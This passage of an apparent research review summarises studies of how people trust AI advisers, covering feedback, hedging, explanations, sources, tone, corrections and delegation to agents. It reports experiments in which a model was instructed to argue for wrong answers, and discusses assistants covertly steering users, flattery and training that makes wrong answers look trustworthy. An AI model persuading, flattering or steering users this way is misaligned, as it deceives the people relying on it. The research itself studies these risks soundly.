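| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
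| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record more often than one with a bad record, but without it the record made no detectable difference. In experiment 2, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in experiment 3, where they chose at random which participants received feedback. They found the same pattern. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded more people than the one that had been right (48% against 38%), but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

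The 67% and 21% in experiment 3 are both rates of accepting bad advice. Every participant's fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and on that question the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of the people who had learned that the adviser was reliable gave up a correct answer. They had learned from feedback how good the adviser had been so far, but not how to recognise its first mistake.

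Even with feedback, 61% of participants in experiment 1 followed an adviser that had been wrong every time, though they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Their behavior may have been more reasonable than it seems. The fifth question was among those they were least sure about, and the researchers calculated that about 40% of people with so little confidence would switch answers by chance. Also, someone who initially expected 80% accuracy, and gave that expectation as much weight as 20 earlier results, would still expect 67% accuracy after four errors, which is better than guessing.

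Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it rather than gain it. The high starting point is clear from experiment 4, where in the first conversation the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. But the results suggest that people can also gain trust. In experiment 3, 67% of participants switched after feedback had confirmed four right answers, compared with 38% of those who had heard four right answers without confirmation. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups of about 50. An unplanned comparison in experiment 4 found a rise from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after four confirmed right answers (*p* = 0.041), although the result was weaker in another version of the analysis.

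### Resisting a false claim without doubting its source

People could sometimes resist false claims without feedback. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, the AI persuaded 81% of the participants who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Across all four experiments, this gap grew with people's initial confidence, from about one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident to about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident.

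Yet people who resisted the adviser's false claims early on still followed it in the fifth conversation about as often as people whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This caution was partly justified, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

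Earlier researchers found that people can sometimes learn how good a human adviser is without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, a task in which people can recognize a poor adviser from implausible answers, such as dating the US Constitution to 1450. In Pescetelli and Yeung's (2021) experiments, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which helps people identify good advisers if their own answers tend to be right.

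Jones and colleagues' design removed most of these clues. Each question had only two options, so no answer could be wildly wrong. In the first four conversations, every participant had been right about two questions and wrong about two, and the adviser agreed with them on two however accurate it was, so participants could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. People often have such clues outside the laboratory, so the experiments probably understate how well people can judge a system on subjects they know.

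### Mistake or intent

After the conversations, participants rated how often the adviser had said things that were wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. In experiment 1, where they received feedback, the average rating was 3.0 for the adviser that had been right in all of the first four conversations, 4.6 for the one right in two and 5.6 for the one right in none. In experiment 2, without feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. These participants had noticed something wrong with the two worse advisers but couldn't tell which was worse, and they followed all three equally often.

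Participants were also unsure why an adviser was wrong. In experiment 1, when an adviser had been wrong in all of the first four conversations, they gave an average rating of 5.7 to the likelihood that it had made errors and 5.9 to the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers had in fact instructed it to do so, and the model could answer the questions correctly without that instruction.

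Participants had little evidence to decide between these two explanations. An adviser that guessed would get four such questions wrong one time in 16, so four errors in a row are only weak evidence of intent. The distinction matters because a user who thinks a system is bad at physics may reasonably trust it with recipes, while a user who thinks it is working against them has reason to doubt everything it tells them. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake deliberate steering for honest error, for example when a shopping assistant pushes its owner's products.

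### Static hints and human advisers

In experiment 3, about half of the participants received a hint instead of a conversation, a single line that gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons. Conversations were much more persuasive. In the fifth round, 42% of participants switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. But feedback had a similar effect on both. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

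In percentage points, a good record made more difference in conversation (46 against 19). But when the researchers tested the difference in odds, they found no clear sign of this (*p* = 0.57). They infer that people learn how much an adviser's answer is worth as a cue, much as Yu and colleagues' participants learned how far to trust a warning light. Talking makes the adviser more persuasive, whether its record is good or bad. A secondary measure, how far people's confidence moved, suggested that a record mattered more in conversation, but the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

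Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online, had some of them act as the human advisers, and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the figures were about 71% and 48%. Only the AI clearly benefited from a good record. Human advisers persuaded 51% of people after being right four times and 45% after being right twice, a difference that could be due to chance.

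This doesn't show that people prefer AI to human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had just taken the same quiz. The researchers assigned them an answer to defend, which contradicted their own in 48% of conversations. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback could confirm that such an adviser was right, but their explanation may still have given people little reason to rely on them again. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no average aversion to AI when the human alternative was not an expert.

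### How far the results apply

All the evidence about missing feedback comes from psychology undergraduates at one US university, whose average age was about 21. Experiment 4 had an older and more varied sample but no group without feedback. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about their own money or health.

The researchers also chose questions that people find hard. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The results therefore apply best to subjects where users' own judgement helps them little. They apply less well to a nurse who asks a chatbot about nursing, although in these experiments people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion.

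Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the adviser was also told to persuade, and in some groups it had to defend a false answer in each of the first four conversations. An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes less consistently and may back down when a user challenges it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, sometimes gave in despite its instructions. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often. Newer models' errors may therefore be no easier to catch, but nobody has yet used a newer model to repeat the comparison in which users got no feedback.

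Finally, participants either learned the correct answer every time or never did. Someone who uses a chatbot for months will occasionally learn from a colleague, a doctor or a web search that it was wrong. These experiments, with five conversations in one session, don't show whether occasional feedback would be enough, or how people would respond if they didn't fully trust its source.

### When an AI system corrects a human expert

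Clients of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers also depend on advice they can't check. When an AI system visibly corrects the expert, the client gets some feedback on the expert's work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how these corrections affect the client's trust in the expert and in the AI.

In the study, 157 people recruited online each played a student choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. The adviser was simulated and followed a script, and participants could not check her advice. In three of the six groups, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. In two groups, the adviser used no AI and found any error herself by consulting a rule book. In two others, she asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, and in the remaining two, the assistant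 monitored the conversation and flagged errors automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants then rated the adviser's expertise and how likely they would be to use her again, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| AI's role | Use again, no error | Use again, after error | Expertise, no error | Expertise, after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 | 6.38 | 5.37 |
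| Adviser calls on it | 6.10 | 4.89 | 6.13 | 5.20 |
| Monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.01 | 5.45 |

The error clearly damaged the adviser's standing, even though it did the student no harm. Without AI, it also reduced her overall trust rating from 84.6 to 63.9 out of 100. Willingness to use her again fell by 1.97 points without AI, by 1.21 when she called on the assistant and by 0.61 when it monitored her automatically. The declines were smaller with AI, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect of AI on the loss of trust.

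Participants trusted the AI assistant about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there had been no mistake to catch, but their trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell on two of three measures. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clients still hold the human responsible, although they didn't ask participants who was responsible.

A simpler explanation for the AI's ratings is that participants saw it succeed only once. One success should barely change the opinion of someone who already expects a system to work. Given the spread of the ratings, a rise of less than about half a point on the seven-point scale would not have been statistically significant. Participants also never saw the AI fail or learned how it had found the error, so they had little basis for judging it separately.

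When clients can't judge advice themselves, this kind of feedback depends on which errors someone catches. Kim and colleagues had no group in which the error went unnoticed, but an adviser whose error went unnoticed would look to the client just like one who had made no error. By these ratings, she would keep more of the client's trust than an adviser whose mistake someone found and fixed. The AI was also right whenever it intervened. If it had wrongly flagged a valid course, participants would have had no way to know and might well have blamed the adviser for a mistake she hadn't made.

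## How confidence, explanations and tone affect trust

Users who can't check an answer often judge it by how sure it sounds, whether it gives reasons or sources, how long it is and how friendly it seems. Any of these cues can change how much they trust the answer, but a cue helps them find mistakes only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and begins some of its answers with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". If it hedges on 8 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer is right 44% of the time and an unhedged one 88% of the time. A user who checks only the 18 hedged answers will find half of the mistakes. But if it hedges on a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time. The hedges may then lower users' trust without helping them tell which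 answers are more likely to be wrong.

### What the model knows and what users can tell

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this internal confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right. Chatbots don't usually display it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information users can get from the text alone.

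In their first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it normally gives, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and always scoring the right answer higher would give 1.

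| Model | Model's internal confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, even though the models had useful information about their own mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. A user who expected the models' usual performance would have been too confident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why users had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

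A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the answers and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest answers gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with a long one. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

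Hedges strongly affected users' confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that hedged only when its internal confidence was low. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, users' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a system that always hedged this way. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the hedges, so the simulation could understate the benefit.

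Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find the right one.

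### When the system says it is unsure

People react to small differences in how an answer expresses confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I would answer it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Some near-synonyms had very different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All of these rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between hedges and assurances is therefore more reliable than the exact order of the phrases.

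Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied hedging by an AI in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet. Most participants also saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. In two of the groups, the AI hedged on half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

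| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, both by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence that the first person works better, because the two hedging groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system than those who saw impersonal ones. A company that wants people to keep using its product may therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they seemed to help users most.

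The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Hedges could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking helps most when the AI is wrong, and in an exploratory analysis of this group, hedges raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on those it got right. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had only the model and their own knowledge to rely on, which helps to explain why that study found no gain in accuracy.

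Hedges on some answers may also make people warier of the others. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

People who worked without the AI did best, because the AI was wrong so often. Access to its unhedged answers raised accuracy by 10.6 points on questions it got right and lowered it by 31.7 points on those it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better system, it would have to be right more than about 75% of the time for access to raise overall accuracy.

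### The cost of confident errors

Users can lose trust in a system that sounds sure but turns out to be wrong, and later good performance may not quickly restore that trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

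For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and its confidence was generally higher on right answers. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence scores between 70% and 100%. After these five errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also less often correct when judging whether the AI was right (78% against 89%).

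The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
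| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no clear effect on people's bets, and more errors reduced them only up to a point. People who saw five or more errors later relearned how to read the confidence scores and became better at judging the AI, but their bets barely rose.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants could also bet that the AI was wrong. Someone who thought it was always wrong could have bet 10 cents against every answer. A lower bet therefore shows that people were less sure they could tell when the AI was right. Being able to tell may matter as much to users as the AI's average accuracy.

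Underconfidence also lowered people's earnings. When the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, people's later bets fell by less than after confident errors, but they then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. So a developer can't solve the problem by making a system hedge on everything.

The average session lasted under seven minutes, so the finding of "very slow recovery" covers only 45 quick questions. Participants also saw a number beside every answer and learned the correct answer each time, so the results may not apply to chatbot users who get no feedback.

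### Explanations and sources

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had long hoped that explanations would help people see when a system was wrong. The study used older systems for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Unlike these systems, chatbots give explanations without being asked. Their explanations are arguments for an answer and may have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

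*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for chatbot answers. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than their confidence in the right ones.

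Asking ChatGPT to explain further didn't help much. When participants retried the same questions with follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step", they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive, but they fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer text makes people more confident without improving their judgment.

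In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about 48% do). Theta was right half of the time, and the researchers varied whether it gave an explanation and whether it gave links to sources. Participants did not learn the correct answers.

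Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Both features made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. If a plausible explanation makes people less likely to ask about a wrong answer, they lose a chance to find the mistake.

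Self-contradictory explanations did help people reject wrong answers. In the earlier study, one participant read in ChatGPT's output that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted them twice. In the main experiment, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. A consistent explanation can also support a wrong answer, since a model can reason correctly from a false premise.

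Sources help when they are relevant and people read them. In 11 cases in the ChatGPT study, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of these. One participant accepted ChatGPT's calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that it used the wrong board size. But in 4 other cases, people checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

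People often don't open the links. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants said they had used what they read in the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One participant explained that it was enough for a link's title to match the AI's answer. Earlier researchers found that AI search tools often cite sources that don't support their claims, and that people tend to trust an answer more when it has references, even invented ones. References can therefore raise trust in both right and wrong answers among users who don't open them.

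Experienced users seem to know that they should look at reasons and sources. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) observed 15 people doing hiring, financial or legal tasks with a chatbot. A hidden observer sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse or had it correct them. When participants described what affected their trust, they most often mentioned how well the reasoning flowed and whether the answer was based on sources. They were strict about calculations, classifications and references, where mistakes were obvious, and more forgiving of gaps in open-ended work.

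The combination makes sense, but people can only judge how an argument flows, and a fluent argument isn't necessarily sound. It may also let mistakes in open-ended tasks go unnoticed. A risk analysis that omits the most serious risk can do more damage than an arithmetic error, and the reader is less likely to notice the omission.

### Telling users what a system does badly

A developer can also tell users in advance where a system is likely to fail. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their study of skin-lesion predictions. Before the 15 cases, one group received little information about the model, and three others saw examples of its confident predictions, its unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

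Whether the examples showed the model at its best or at its worst made no difference. The warning about image changes had an inconsistent effect on how well people's case-by-case ratings matched the model's performance. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of performance. The warned group differed significantly from the low-information group on three of the six for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The warning had no reliable effect on scores from the general trust questionnaire.

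The cases people saw seemed to matter far more. They accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people respond more to the work a system does than to what someone tells them about it.

That conclusion may be too strong, because some of the difference comes from how the study measured calibration. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70 out of 100. If the model got 70% of one person's cases right and 50% of the other's, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points too trusting. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, but participants never learned which lesions were malignant, so they had little chance to find out when the model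 was wrong.

General warnings probably do even less, since a warning with the same wording for every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Ding and colleagues' chatbot displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes" whenever the software estimated that a participant trusted it too much. When this warning appeared on its own, the software's trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. The estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, so it could have missed smaller changes in attitude.

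### How people notice that something is wrong

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. They asked mostly open questions about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as plausible facts. Of the 187 people who used language models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% weren't sure.

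Among respondents who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, for example because answers were inconsistent or wrong. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Ryser and colleagues reasonably propose intuition as an additional influence on trust, but 5% is a small share, and people can't report errors that their intuition missed. A survey of hallucinations that people noticed will overrepresent those that were easy to notice, and it can't measure how often the same people missed a well-written falsehood.

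Of the users, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the large losses happened during the survey, when people who had never heard of hallucinations saw an example. One wrote that every answer AI had given them now made them feel insecure. Learning that fluent answers could be false reduced these people's trust more than using the system had, presumably because they had taken the errors they missed for correct answers.

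Many users adjusted their checking to the importance of the task. About half (51%) said they verified answers selectively, while 38% said they always did and 11% never. One participant trusted the information "100%" when it was acceptable to be wrong and 70–80% when it had to be right. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the question matters more, so these figures make more sense as a rule for when to rely on it. An answer that is probably right may be good enough for choosing a film but not for a university essay. These self-reports need some caution, because a few participants who claimed to verify everything admitted elsewhere in the survey that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically.

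### Tone and agreement

In Ding and colleagues' study, an answer's structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable participants thought it was, even when its content was correct. One participant said that imprecise vocabulary in a legal answer destroyed trust, but recognised that it might be only a translation problem. Tone can be a fair clue to reliability when it reflects skill, since a lawyer who misuses legal terms probably knows less law. It is a weaker clue with a language model, which can write in a professional style about subjects on which it is unreliable. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier work in which a confident tone and coherent language led users to overestimate what a model could do.

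In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges had no significant effect on how human-like people found the AI. But a few participants suspected that it hedged for appearances, for instance to seem thoughtful or to avoid blame. If users see a hedge as good manners or legal protection, they have less reason to check the answer.

A warm or flattering system may agree with users even when they are wrong. Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback judge a system's accuracy by whether it agrees with their own confident answers, and flattery makes agreement an unreliable guide. Suppose a system would be right 90% of the time if it answered independently, but it repeats the user's view half of the time. If the user is guessing between two options, the system will agree 75% of the time instead of 50%, while its accuracy will fall from 90% to 70%. A user who takes agreement as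 a sign of accuracy will then trust the system more as its performance gets worse.

Flattery does the most harm to people who know the least about the subject. An expert who is right 95% of the time would get more right answers from a system that copied the expert's view, but would learn nothing from them. This example shows how flattery could raise trust while lowering accuracy, but not how often it does. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues varied warmth or flattery, so we can't tell from their experiments whether flattery would fool users.

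### Corrections and apologies

After a system makes a mistake, its developer might try to restore trust by having it apologise, explain what went wrong or correct the answer. De Visser and colleagues (2018), cited by Ding and colleagues, describe explanation and correction as the main strategies for repairing trust.

In Ding and colleagues' sessions, participants' estimated trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. It rose more often, in seven of ten cases, when the chatbot added an explanation without changing the answer. These counts are far too small to compare the two strategies, and the researchers did not design the study to test them. But if this pattern held in general, it would be worrying, because a chatbot would gain more trust by explaining an unchanged answer than by correcting it.

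Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw that the user had missed. The Bayesian formula predicts the same. If a user expects most answers to be right, a wrong answer that seems right slightly raises their estimate of the system's accuracy, and admitting the error replaces that small rise with a larger fall. If the user had already noticed the mistake, admitting it would not lower their trust further and might show that the system can find its own errors. An honest system therefore loses the most trust when it admits errors that users have missed, which are the ones they most need to hear about.

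An apology on its own is even harder to interpret. Language models often change their answers when a user challenges them, and sometimes when the user just asks again. If a chatbot apologises and backs down whether or not it was right, the user can't learn anything about the original answer from the apology. People may also take the reversal as a bad sign. When ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to simple questions, one participant in Kim and colleagues' study of explanations said they trusted it less. Others asked more questions until they had resolved the contradiction, which is the better response, and one of them reached the right answer that way.

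Ding and colleagues tested corrections, not apologies, so their results don't show whether an apology adds anything to a corrected answer. The betting game suggests even good performance restores confidence slowly, at least over a few minutes. An apology that restored confidence faster would help the user only if the system had also become more accurate.

### Cues that separate right answers from wrong ones

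The cues differ in what they do to users' acceptance of right and wrong answers.

| Cue | Effect on users | Helps separate right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | More confidence in the answer | No |
| Consistent explanation | More acceptance of right and wrong answers | No |
| Contradiction in an explanation | Less acceptance of wrong answers | Yes, if users notice it |
| Links to sources | More acceptance of right answers, less of wrong ones | Yes, if the sources are relevant |
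| Hedge placed at random | Less acceptance overall | Only by prompting users to check |
| Hedge matched to the model's confidence | Less confidence in doubtful answers | Yes, in a simulation |
| The same warning on every answer | Little change | No |

The helpful cues either contain information about the particular answer or lead the user to find some. Any of them could stop working if developers trained systems to look trustworthy. Kim and colleagues suggest that models give detailed explanations partly because developers train them on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. Such training could also remove visible contradictions from wrong answers and add respectable-looking links to them. It could also discourage hedges, because people were less willing to use the system that said "I'm not sure", even though they answered more questions correctly with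 its help.

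## When an AI agent acts for the user: what people want to approve and what they check

An AI agent can do harm directly because it takes actions such as sending messages or editing files, while a chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until someone acts on it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, give the example of fixing a software bug. A chatbot suggests a fix that the programmer can read and reject, but an agent edits the files, runs the tests and saves the result under the programmer's name, with few chances for the programmer to stop it.

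Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, affect other people, or commit the user to something, such as a purchase. The user therefore has to decide whether the agent should act at all, as well as whether it will do the job properly. Li and colleagues' meta-analysis showed that people are less willing to accept AI that carries out a task than AI that only gives advice, but we can't tell from this average which actions people mind.

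### Which tasks people would hand over

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one scenario from every area. Their main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), with 2 meaning a moderate amount.

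| Area | Example of a scenario | Average reply |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Suggesting explanations for symptoms | 1.95 |
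| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the averages are fairly close together. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise people's reluctance about health and professional work, but creative work scored slightly lower than physical health or the workplace. People also disagreed within a single area, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17.0% of replies were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none". People most often asked for complete automation in communication (25.3%) and most often refused automation in mental health (31.8%).

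The researchers then estimated how each of people's other answers about the same task was related to this preference, holding the rest constant. Five factors were statistically significant.

| Factor | Change in the preference (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wish for the AI to lead a human-AI team, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.16 |
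| Expected savings, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |

Trust has by far the strongest relationship with people's preference, but they rated both in the same sitting, so the survey can't show that one causes the other. Wanting the AI to lead is also close to wanting it to do more of the work. The worry about fulfilment is a more distinct reason, since someone may trust an agent to write a good story and still want to write their own.

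Concern about privacy was unrelated to the preference once the analysis included the other factors. Privacy may still matter, because people who fear for their data may trust the agent less, and that effect would appear in the analysis as an effect of trust. Concern was highest for mental health and personal finance, where many people refused any automation.

Willingness to pay didn't follow willingness to delegate. Travel had the highest average willingness to delegate in the table, but the median price people would pay for a one-off automated service was $5 for travel and $15 for workplace tasks. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those who would pay, trust was not significantly related to the amount. Because a packing list is trivial, someone may happily leave it to an agent but offer little for the service.

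People also seem to want a substantial role when they use AI agents at work. Wheeler and colleagues compare their results with an audit by Shao and colleagues (2025), which covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. That preference may be reasonable, since a worker may have to answer for the result even when an expert judges that an agent could do the task unaided.

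Wheeler and colleagues didn't collect expert ratings, so their survey can't show whether people want more control than they need in other areas of life. Their respondents trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an AI agent alone (3.02). Most respondents already liked AI and used it often, and all were judging hypothetical agents that had not done anything wrong.

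### The wish to approve

Respondents who would accept some automation also described how they would want the AI to do the task. Of 2,156 usable replies, 66% included a request for help or suggestions, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the work, and 26% included both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for this arrangement, in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say.

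They present it as a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the replies explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. Perhaps few people care about approval. Or perhaps it doesn't occur to them until an agent has acted without it, as happened to the students in Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*

The researchers had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can run commands, browse the web, change files and send messages. The students did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

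| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Drafting and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
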